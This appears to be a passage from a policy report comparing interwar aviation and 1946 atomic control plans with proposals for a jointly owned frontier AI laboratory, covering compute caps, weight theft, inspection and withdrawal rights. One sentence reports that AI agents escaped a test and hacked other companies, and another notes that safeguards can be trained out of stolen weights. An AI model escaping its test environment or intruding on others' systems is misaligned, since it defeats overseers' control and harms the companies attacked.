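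The report therefore proposed that an Atomic Development Authority should own the uranium mines, the plants and reactors that made bomb material, and all research on atomic explosives. States would keep other research and the safer kinds of power reactor, under licence and inspection. Any national uranium mine would then be a "red light", because opening one would be illegal whatever its stated purpose. The ban on unapproved heavy airframes in the French memorandum of April 1932 (Conf. D. 115) would have worked the same way.

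The atomic plan also addressed a weakness in the French plan, which left aircraft factories under national control. The Authority would have taken over the dangerous factories and laboratories.

But the warning would work only if someone detected the violation. The consultants thought that existing knowledge of uranium deposits made detection manageable. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, wrongly believed that the Soviet Union lacked enough good ore to build a bomb soon. The distinction between safe and dangerous activities was also less reliable than it looked. The report expected the Authority to supply national reactors with "denatured" fuel that was useless for bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this is not technically possible.

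The plan addressed the risk of seizure by spreading the Authority's plants among countries in a strategic balance. If the system collapsed, each major power could take over the plants on its territory, and none would be far ahead. Noel Baker had wanted to keep his air bases away from the great powers altogether. Balance was probably more realistic for large industrial plants, although it offered nothing to countries without plants.

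### Baruch's changes and the veto

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch's version, announced on 14 June 1946, gave the Authority "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities and left more of the mining and refining to private companies. He added "immediate, swift and sure punishment" for violators and insisted that no state could use its Security Council veto to avoid this. He also wanted to begin with a survey of raw materials.

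The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy those they had, and only then discuss how to check compliance (OSTI's *International Control*). Each state would punish violations under its own laws, so Soviet courts would have judged any violation by the Soviet Union.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's plan |
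|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | Authority owns them | Authority owns or manages them | No international ownership |
| Inspection | Supports ownership | Supports ownership, after an early survey of resources | A UN committee checks compliance |
| Veto | No special rule | Does not apply to atomic matters | Applies |
| American bombs | Given up at the end | Given up at the end | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |

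Much of the public argument was about the veto. Acheson and the journalist Walter Lippmann thought Baruch was wrong to make so much of it. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, explained that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, including by going to war, without the Council's permission. Abolishing the veto would have added some legal authority to a war against the Soviet Union, but no military strength. This seems right about a violation by a great power, but the veto would have mattered more in a case against a smaller state with a powerful ally.

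Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto over punishments was essential, which made it hard for him to compromise. At the end of December, ten members of the Commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council, and the plan went no further.

### Why atomic control failed

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure had more than enough causes. Better diplomacy would probably not have prevented it, because each side had strong reasons to refuse what the other most wanted.

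The order of the stages was one obstacle. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium and its progress early on, while the United States could go on making bombs. Wallace compared these secrets to the only two cards the Soviet Union held. Once the United States had learned them, it could have abandoned the process and lost little. Gromyko's order was just as one-sided, since the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone had shown that inspection worked.

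No timetable could solve the problem of inspection, because foreign officials who saw enough to rule out a secret bomb project would also have learned where to attack Soviet plants. Stalin opposed admitting foreign inspectors in any case, and after Hiroshima he was committed to building a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Soviet officials also distrusted the proposed international owner. The physicist D. V. Skobel'tsyn, who advised their delegation, expected any international authority to be American in practice.

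American support was shallow too. Many officials wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

### What states would share

The aviation standards succeeded because every country gained from compatibility. An airliner that crosses five countries needs radio procedures that work in all of them, and a government that rejects the common procedure mostly inconveniences its own airline. The country with the most aircraft gains the most. But states did not agree on units of measurement. Those that used metric units kept pressing the majority to adopt them, and in 1946 the organization could only appoint a committee to study the question.

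Shared ownership would have required the leader to give up an advantage. In 1944 the United States refused to exchange its lead in long-distance aircraft for a share in an international airline. In 1946 it proposed international ownership, but meant to keep its atomic bombs until the last stage. The Soviet Union, which was behind, refused a plan that would have stopped it from catching up. A weaker state may therefore reject shared ownership as firmly as a leader does if it expects to catch up by itself.

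Lilienthal later concluded that the whole approach had been a mistake. In lectures in 1963, he called the search for a "Grand Solution" to the atom an illusion. He said experts had accepted it because the bomb was so powerful that only an equally sweeping remedy seemed adequate.

American officials had also overestimated what they were being asked to give up. Many expected their monopoly on the atomic bomb to last for many years, although two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years and one month after the first American test.

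## Plans for an internationally owned AI laboratory

Several researchers have proposed that governments jointly own a laboratory for frontier models, the most capable AI models at any given time. Most of these plans concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do almost all the intellectual work people do. Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialized chips. Training produces numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the training.

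The plans differ most in what they would let other laboratories do:

| Design | Owner of the laboratory | Frontier training elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive laboratory (MAGIC) | Treaty members collectively | Illegal |
| Coalition project ("Intelsat for AGI") | Shareholders, with an American majority | Only with the project's approval |
| Shared research center (CERN model) | Member states | Allowed |
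| Treaty without a laboratory | No joint owner | Restricted for everyone |

### An exclusive laboratory

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed the most restrictive plan. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Any state could join, and the United States and China might lead it. Members would support the laboratory collectively, but the proposal does not specify ownership shares or a voting rule.

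Governments would enforce the monopoly by limiting training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ calculations. By outside estimates, OpenAI had already used about 20 times as many for GPT-4, which it released that March. Companies would therefore have had to stop training models as large as some they were already selling. They could have kept training smaller models and specialized ones, such as those for medical imaging.

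Members would order cloud-computing companies to block larger training runs and would check one another's enforcement. They would also track advanced chips and refuse to sell chips, chip designs or chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

The limit would have to fall over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount they needed halved every year, for example, the limit would have to fall to an eighth of its original level after three years to ban the same models. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted members to lower the limit as methods improved. But each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the ban and make it harder to police.

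MAGIC would occupy a secure site in a neutral country such as Singapore, which has strong relations with both the United States and China. Its most sensitive computers would not be connected to the internet. Researchers would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives and risk prison if they revealed secrets. They would also promise not to do similar work after leaving.

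The researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for versions they could prove safe before building anything stronger. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Members would first share scientific results, such as new medical treatments, and later the profits from more general systems. *Taking control* (2023) combines the same laboratory with a global cap on compute and argues that the cap would let researchers work without having to race anyone.

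Hausenloy and colleagues suggested that the United States and a few other countries could start with national bans on frontier training, which might later become a treaty. Those countries would have to stop before they knew whether others would follow. Hausenloy and colleagues did not try to show that governments would agree to their plan.

### A coalition with weighted votes

A less restrictive design is modeled on Intelsat, an international organization that owned and ran communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded it in 1964. Each member's votes depended on how much it used the system, so the United States began with 60.1 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent on top of the US share, so at least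 some European countries had to agree.

Intelsat covered the whole world within five years. Under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, the United States accepted a 40 percent cap on its share of the votes, and the American company that managed the satellites later lost that role.

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers this proof that governments can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance. The example does support that conclusion, but armed forces set up their own satellite systems, so the United States did not have to share the most sensitive uses. Forethought acknowledges that AGI would have more important military applications. It also points out that the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites.

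A more detailed plan followed in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence with one another, and the other four are important to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries and large companies could buy shares:

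| Holder | Share of equity | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for non-members |
| Later investors | 23% | Countries only |

The United States could make routine decisions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). However, the draft treaty leaves out the condition about founders.

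This omission could matter because companies would have no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and only the remaining 77 percent counted in a vote, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 percent, just over two-thirds. It could then make even major decisions by itself under the draft treaty, whereas it would need the support of five other founders under the fuller proposal.

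Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, and would have to accept oversight to check that they were not giving the model the ability to automate AI research. The 10²⁷ limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, and private companies could still do a good deal of work below it. The project would hire one or more companies to develop its own models.

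Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. If technically possible, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders. Leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to "kill switches" for the data centers. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project after it has built AGI.

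The proposal does not explain whether one leader could use a kill switch alone. If one could, New Zealand could shut down the whole project during a dispute. If all nine founders had to act together, the United States could block any use of the switches against it. Requiring several founders, but not all, to act together would avoid both problems.

Countries that did not join could still benefit if they did no unauthorized frontier training and did not attack members. They would get restricted access to the models, trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share the 10 percent of equity, half divided equally and half by population. India, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, would get about 0.9 percent, compared with 52 percent for the United States. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

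The treaty would be temporary, and members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat's members renegotiated their agreement in the same way. But the United States had little to fear from sharing control of satellites, whereas a country that held a majority in an AGI project for several years might become too powerful for the others to bargain with.

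Forethought presents the plan as tentative and expects many of its details to be wrong. It considers such a plan useful because a crisis might suddenly make governments willing to set up a joint project, and they would then need something specific to work from.

### A research center on the model of CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for a center that would not have a monopoly. Its member states pay according to their national incomes, and each has one vote on its council. Its convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. Members may build their own accelerators, although few could afford one as large.

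An AI center of this kind could help countries without a leading AI company share the cost of chips and researchers, without needing permission from the United States or China. Openness would be a problem because publishing the weights of a dangerous model would give it to everyone. The center could publish its safety research and keep the weights secret, but then it would be much less like CERN.

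Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed in 2024 that Europe pool its AI resources in a way similar to CERN. European countries have since agreed to set up a European Future AI Lab, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The public-private lab would work on frontier models and reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese providers. It has initial funding of more than €1 billion and is planned to open in the second quarter of 2027.

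The European lab's funding would be small for a frontier laboratory. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue, nearly a thousand times as much. The European lab could still do useful research, but it would need far more money to compete with the leading companies on scale.

The Italian blogger Kettmaier (2026), in *Il CERN dell'intelligenza artificiale non è un centro di ricerca*, argues that founding a European CERN for AI would be a constitutional act as well as the creation of a research center, because it would determine who owns and governs what. The comparison with CERN alone does not answer those questions, because CERN's members are all states, while a public-private laboratory also has to satisfy its corporate partners.

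### Treaties without a joint laboratory

Governments could also restrict AI training without building anything together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligent AI, published a draft agreement of this kind in 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training, forbid some research, and check compliance partly by tracking chips.

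States could share the benefits of AI without joint ownership. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" plan, in which states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and restrict non-participating states' access to chips and other essentials.

Under such a treaty, governments would not have to argue over shares and votes, but they would still have to inspect one another. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five international security arrangements and concluded that verification was essential. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons program until defectors exposed it. The United States rejected one proposal for verifying the convention because it might have revealed companies' secrets.

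Inspection is not always enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency could inspect nuclear sites in Iran, but an Iranian opposition group, not the agency, exposed the country's secret program in 2002. The agency can report violations but must leave sanctions to the United Nations Security Council and individual governments. Russia halted inspections under its New START nuclear treaty with the United States in 2022. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but it became harder for either to confirm that the other was.

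Large data centers use so much electricity that they are easier to find than laboratories that grow bacteria. But inspectors would also need to find out what the chips were computing, without learning how to copy the model.

### What governments and companies have endorsed

Most official and company statements in 2026 have supported outside testing or slower development, not joint ownership. On 28 July, employees of AI companies including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, 2026), and the letter had 1,324 signatures by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

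Employees of frontier AI labs signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. TheZvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they wanted governments to prepare these tools for later and were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Their request would leave the companies privately owned.

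Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the letter and soon went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of development, and democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

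In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible American legislation. It would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without restraint. One suggested limit was a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, and did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A laboratory owned jointly by the United States and China would fit badly with that aim, but one owned by a coalition of democracies might not.

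In June, Anthropic had seemed more open to a pause when it called for a global agreement to slow or temporarily stop AI development, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

In a May 2023 post, OpenAI's leaders suggested that major governments could set up a project for existing efforts to join, or that developers could agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grew. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked into at least two other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said something closer to the second suggestion, that developers might have to pace their work so that society could adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

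Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have each published plans for regulation. In *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, Constantin (2026) found that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the American government's role.

Governments have taken similar positions. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and supervision by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The same month, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). This body would supervise laboratories owned by others.

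China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by Chinese and foreign experts, mentions this proposal and recommends a framework centered on the United Nations. It emphasizes giving every country access to the technology and a part in making the rules.

The European Future AI Lab is the closest governments have come to joint ownership. It would add a new laboratory and leave existing ones with their present owners.

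### Who would control it

A laboratory with a monopoly on AGI could give enormous power to whoever controlled it. Forethought counts this as a disadvantage of a joint project compared with regulated private companies. But it thinks a joint project would be safer than one run by the United States alone, because each member would demand protection from the others. The draft treaty would also forbid developers from making the AI loyal to any one country or person.

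Both of these judgments seem reasonable, so the strength of the objection depends on what would happen without an international laboratory. If several companies would remain close competitors under effective regulation, merging their work would concentrate power. But if one government was about to take over the leading company, sharing control with eight other governments would spread power.

*Thoughts on AGI and world government* raises the problem that a coalition might have fewer outside checks on its power than a single country would, even if it had more internal ones. If one country led in AGI, others could threaten to go to war or cut off parts for making chips unless it gave them access to the weights. They would have less leverage over a coalition that was stronger and already included the chip suppliers.

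### Joining, leaving and stealing the weights

A joint project could also start a race. Forethought wants it to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it would be far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. This would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts in exchange for more control. Countries outside the project would see the larger training runs first, with no guarantee that the slowdown would follow. Some might speed up their own work, while others might rush to train a strong model before joining, to get better terms.

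The main replies are that outsiders would share in the benefits and that rule-breakers would lose access to trade and chips. These incentives should work fairly well on small countries, but less well on China, which could try to build its own chips, or on the United States if it decided to leave. Half of the project's computers, and probably most of its staff, would be on American territory.

Splitting the encrypted weights would make leaving the laboratory less attractive, but a model has to be decrypted to run. The split would therefore protect stored copies better than copies in use, unless the chips kept the weights hidden from their operators.

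Theft is a related problem, because each new member adds more people and sites to protect. A reader of the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that stopping the technology from spreading would be hard, if not impossible, and that this alone might make the project undesirable. To reduce this risk, Hausenloy and colleagues would let many countries join the ban but few take part in the most sensitive research.

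They also cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that governments can keep a large secret. But the philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz summarizes, drew the opposite lesson. Soviet spies had penetrated the project, and Ord concluded that even with similar security, key ideas about AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. Ord's lesson is more relevant, because a joint laboratory would mainly have to keep its secrets from rival governments, which the Manhattan Project failed to do.

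Model weights might still be safer in a joint laboratory than in private companies, since governments could impose stricter security. Ideas are harder to protect, because a researcher can pass them on from memory.

### Slower progress

Critics could argue that an international laboratory would be slow and bureaucratic. Supporters of MAGIC partly want it to be slow, since its researchers would deliberately hold back more capable models. But Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than a single institution, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. Each extra laboratory would make security harder.

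Past international projects have had mixed results. Intelsat met its targets quickly, with one company managing the work and others competing for contracts. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France that Hausenloy and colleagues cite as a precedent, has been much slower. In 2006 its members expected to start it up in 2016, but they now expect research to begin in 2034. Some of the delay is due to the difficulty of fusion rather than joint ownership, but members have also insisted on building parts of the reactor in their own countries, which has made the work harder to coordinate.

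A slow project would be dangerous if countries outside it kept developing AI. Forethought counts falling behind competitors as one risk of more bureaucracy. Slower progress is therefore an advantage only if the restrictions on outside training work, which depends heavily on China.

### Including both the United States and China

The United States and China are both members of ITER, so they can share a research facility. But neither country can yet use fusion power to gain an economic or military advantage, whereas both already use AI for these purposes.

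Forethought assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founding member, so its plan invites China to join later. To make this easier, the plan also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, even though Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. China would gain the right to buy frontier chips, which would presumably require the United States to relax its export controls. Amodei wants to keep those controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety.

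China would get little influence in return for accepting the project's limits. Even if it bought the entire 23 percent available to later investors, it could not block a major decision without help from other countries. Hatz cites a warning by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will see a plan as unfair if it preserves one country's lead, as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. They point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

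Supporters of a coalition can answer that China might still prefer limited influence to none, especially if it believed the coalition would succeed without it. This is plausible if China is far behind, but China would have less reason to accept limited influence if it expected to catch up. China might agree to join if it had equal votes, but the United States probably would not. A treaty without a laboratory would avoid the dispute over votes, though each country would still have to let the other check how it used its data centers.

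## Comparing the aviation plans with the AI plans

Under both the French airline plan and the proposals for a joint AI laboratory, an international body would own the most dangerous versions of a useful technology, while states and companies would keep the rest. But aircraft and AI models differ in how easily people can measure, hide, steal and share them, so the comparison works for only some decisions. Few authors have made it in detail, and the comparisons below are original except where a source is cited.

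### How other authors have used aviation

Simon Chesterman's essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) reviews Zaidi's book on technological internationalism and two others. According to Chesterman, Zaidi's book mentions AI in only one sentence, on its last page. Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore who was principal researcher for the United Nations' AI advisory body, goes further and treats proposals for international experts to govern AI as a continuation of the thinking behind the aviation and atomic plans.

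He is doubtful about them. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials that are unevenly spread around the world, whereas AI is a loose term for something with very wide uses. He found no political interest in creating an AI agency as elaborate as the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also thinks organizations like the United Nations are badly suited to direct participation by companies, and that the most important divide in AI may be between governments and companies rather than between countries.

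The point about a lack of appetite is partly out of date, since the leaders of 21 countries called in September 2026 for a possible international oversight body. But that body would only supervise laboratories, so the point still applies to joint ownership. Chesterman's argument about companies weakens the comparison with 1932 more, because most European airlines at the time depended on subsidies and could hardly have defied their governments.

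In a footnote to *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) describes the interwar plans as one of the few broad-based calls to limit a technology's spread because it seemed dangerous in itself. The footnote also lists Winston Churchill among the supporters of internationalizing air power.

Most authors who look to aviation for a model draw on the part that succeeded. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) propose a scheme, drawing on ICAO and other organizations, that would certify countries whose AI rules met minimum standards. Members could refuse to sell specialized chips to countries without a certificate. The World Internet Conference's report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*, cites the Chicago Convention alongside treaties on nuclear safety, merchant shipping and tobacco.

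ICAO's standards spread because an airline that ignores the common procedures has trouble flying abroad. An AI laboratory could ignore a limit on training without any such difficulty, so trade restrictions would have to supply the pressure to comply.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* argues that the only multilateral approach with a strong historical precedent for powerful technologies with military uses is to prevent their spread and agree on norms for their use. The failures of 1932, 1944 and 1946 support this. Intelsat comes closest to being an exception, but its members did not share their military satellites.

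Hatz argues that comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons can be useful even if the two are not closely alike, because they can give people terms to think with and warnings about approaches that are unlikely to work, and can make ambitious proposals seem open to discussion. A comparison between AI and civil aviation should be useful in the same ways, even though the aviation plans failed.

### Unladen weight and training compute

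The limits on aircraft weight and training compute both rely on proxies for something harder to measure. Delegates at Geneva cared about an aircraft's weight only because it roughly indicated the bomb load the aircraft could carry, and training compute roughly indicates what a model can do.

The two sets of plans also have similar loopholes. The Air Commission's definition of weight left out supplementary fuel tanks. Similarly, a limit on training compute leaves out the computation used to run a model after training, even though developers can often get better answers from a model by running it longer on each question.

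The similarity between the aviation and AI plans does not extend to measurement. An inspector could weigh an aircraft at any time, but could not determine a model's training compute by examining the finished model. The weights show how large the model is but not how long the developer trained it. Inspectors would have to watch the training or rely on records from the chips.

Technical progress makes both limits out of date, but at different speeds. Of four British and Australian aircraft types in the League's questionnaire, the best carried 2.7 times as much per kilogram of unladen weight as the worst. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, a compute limit would become wrong by the same factor in about 17 months. At that rate, a compute limit that took two years to discuss would be out of date before anyone signed it, while a weight limit could still have been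 usable after the same delay.

The right limit may also have to move in both directions. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on training compute would not stop progress, because developers could still use better data and methods, which is a reason to lower the cap over time. But Finke also expects governments to want to raise it in stages as AI becomes safer. Nobody at Geneva planned to raise *x* as airliners became safer, since the danger came from the people who might use them.

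Somebody would therefore have to keep adjusting the number, so the voting rule would matter more than it did for aircraft. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, for example, states coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods by consensus, so a single member can block a change. According to Wasil and colleagues, other governments have accused Russia of blocking updates to the control lists.

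### Seizing an airliner and copying a model

If a state had seized a quarter of the Air Transport Union's fleet, the Union would have kept the other three-quarters, and other countries would have learned of the seizure within hours from the missing flights. A thief who copies an AI model gets all of it, and the laboratory may not notice the theft because it still has its own copy.

A member state that stole the model's weights from a joint laboratory would still need chips to run the model. Suppose a member that hosts 5 percent of the laboratory's chips copies the weights and seizes the data centers on its territory. It could run about one-twentieth as many copies of the model as the laboratory had, but each copy would be just as capable. Seizing chips is much like seizing airliners, because a state can take only those within its reach, but aviation had no equivalent of copying the weights.

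A stolen model would probably also need less conversion than an airliner, which needed bomb racks, a bombsight and a trained crew. A model already has most of its dangerous abilities when training ends, and whoever holds the weights can often remove its safeguards with a little more training.

Dispersal was one of the main safety measures in the earlier plans. Noel Baker wanted to put the League's air bases in several small countries, and the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed spreading atomic plants among the powers, so that no state could seize too much at once. Spreading chips among countries would have the same benefit, but spreading copies of a model's weights would increase the risk of theft, because a thief would have to succeed at only one site.

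### Aerodromes and data centers

Airliners were easy to count because they flew to published timetables, carried registration marks and stood on open aerodromes. Opinions differ on how visible AI is. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research center at Uppsala University that has analyzed 128 arms control treaties, calls AI "comparatively invisible" as a weapon. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes further and rates it as unobservable because it is software, but rates nuclear and chemical weapons as observable because they need special materials or facilities.

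That is right about a finished model on a hard drive, but too broad a claim about frontier training. According to figures Finke cites from the research group Epoch AI, the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and the shortest planned time for a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Other countries would have a good chance of noticing a building site with that large a power supply.

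The comparison therefore holds for counting sites, but not for checking what happens inside them. An inspector could board an airliner and see whether it had bomb racks, but walking through a data center would not show whether its chips were training a forbidden model or running a bank's software.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no obvious nuclear precedent for the checks on software and hardware that an AI treaty might need. Nuclear inspectors can do their job without seeing much valuable research, and they have few enough sites to visit that governments accept the cost. In 2023 it was unclear whether either would be true of AI inspectors.

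### Where dual-use theory places the two cases

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) offer a theory of why states can inspect some technologies and not others. They rate each technology on two scales. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military from civil uses, judging by physical features, methods of development, patterns of deployment and speed of conversion. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

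Inspectors need to see more of a technology when its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and what they see reveals more about other things the state wants to protect when the technology is highly integrated. Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control to fail when both problems occur together, a combination they call the "dead zone".

Vaynman and Volpe rate military and civilian fixed-wing aircraft as highly distinguishable from 1903 to 2020. If so, the delegates of 1932 were worrying about a problem that hardly existed. But the evidence fits fighters better than bombers, which need range and payload as airliners do. Vaynman and Volpe observe that airlines in the 1920s favored larger aircraft with longer ranges and higher payloads, while armed forces in the 1930s prioritized speed and maneuverability. Their discussion of agreements on aircraft, from Versailles to New START, omits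 the Geneva proposals.

The large airliners of 1932 seem to deserve a lower rating by Vaynman and Volpe's own criteria. They were hard to distinguish from bombers. The Ju 52 airliner and the Ju 52 bomber had the same basic airframe and manufacturer, although the bomber needed a good deal of extra equipment. Airliners were also not highly integrated into the civilian economy, since a few trucks could have carried all the traffic of Europe's airlines. Vaynman and Volpe put nuclear energy in a similar position, with civilian and military uses that are hard to tell apart but without wide civilian use, and they think states can control such technologies if they accept intrusive inspection.

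| Technology | Distinguishability | Civilian integration | Whose rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-wing aircraft, 1903–2020 | High | High | Vaynman and Volpe |
| Large airliners in 1932 | Fairly low | Low | Original |
| High-performance computers | Low | High | Vaynman and Volpe |
| Frontier AI training | Low | High, though at few sites | Original |

On this reading, control was more likely to work for airliners than it is for AI. Vaynman and Volpe expect the obstacles to controlling military AI to be insurmountable, because its purpose is hidden in software and inspectors might learn about many other systems. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on their theory and concludes that arms control is unlikely to succeed for AI in general.

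Joint ownership avoids part of this problem. If only one laboratory may train large models, a large training run anywhere else is a violation, whatever its purpose. The French ban on unapproved heavy airframes had the same advantage. But inspectors looking for forbidden training would still need access to ordinary data centers, which handle customers' private work.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, states might do better to limit behavior instead of capabilities. The MacDonald draft, for example, would have banned bombing but let states keep their smaller bombers. But under such a ban, other states learn of a violation only after the damage is done, which was Baldwin's objection in 1932.

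### Sharing orders, chips and revenue

France hoped to win over countries with aircraft industries by dividing the Union's orders among them. Dividing chip orders would be much harder for a joint AI laboratory. Several European countries could build a decent airliner in 1932, but Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and giving Italy or Canada a fair share of that work would mean waiting years for new factories. Data centers would be easier to divide, since many countries have land and can build power stations.

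Revenue is easier to share, provided the enterprise is profitable. European airlines depended mostly on subsidies in 1932, so a country with a 1 percent share in them would have owed about 4.2 million francs a year. If an AI laboratory earned an annual profit of $100 billion and paid it all out, the same share would bring in $1 billion. The Air Transport Union could have offered its members only safety and smaller losses, while an AI laboratory might also offer them money and access to its models. Wasil and colleagues note that the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies already attract members by helping them with peaceful uses of nuclear technology and chemistry.

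The present owners of AI companies are also less willing to sell because AI is likely to be profitable. Governments that paid most of an airline's costs could decide what happened to it, but private investors now pay for most frontier AI. Chesterman reports that companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index counted in 2022. Before joining a shared laboratory, a government would have to buy out, force out or hire its own companies.

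Foreign observers could also look to subsidies for clues about a government's intentions. According to Airminded, British attachés in Berlin reported as early as December 1912 that the German government seemed to be subsidizing airship manufacturers so that civilian airships would meet a minimum military standard. An AI company has good commercial reasons to build the most capable model it can, so outsiders can learn much less from its spending about whether an army also wants the model.

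### The release clause and the right to leave

The Tardieu plan let a bombed state take back the aircraft it had earmarked for the League. The nearest equivalent in an AI agreement is a member's right to leave. Both allow a state to stop cooperating when it feels most threatened, which is when other members are likely to need its help most.

Finke describes how such a right might work in a treaty that caps training compute. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, which is shorter than the notice required by about 72 percent of the 86 agreements in an earlier study. Finke bases the four months on the fastest time in which anyone has built a frontier data center. The aim is to let members leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that obtains enough chips to match the treaty's limit and starts building.

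Four months is enough only if the members detect the outsider's project quickly. Suppose the outsider finishes its data center after four months and then trains a model for three more. If the members detect the project at once and give notice, they can start their own three-month training run after four months and finish at the same time as the outsider. If they take two months to detect it, they finish two months after the outsider. They might still have the better model, because their methods were ahead to begin with.

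The French clause required no waiting period. Air raids are easy to notice, although governments can lie about who carried them out. A rival's AI training run is much easier to hide or dispute. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a state that withdraws to explain which extraordinary events led it to leave, but this has not settled arguments about whether withdrawal is legitimate. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognize North Korea's withdrawal.

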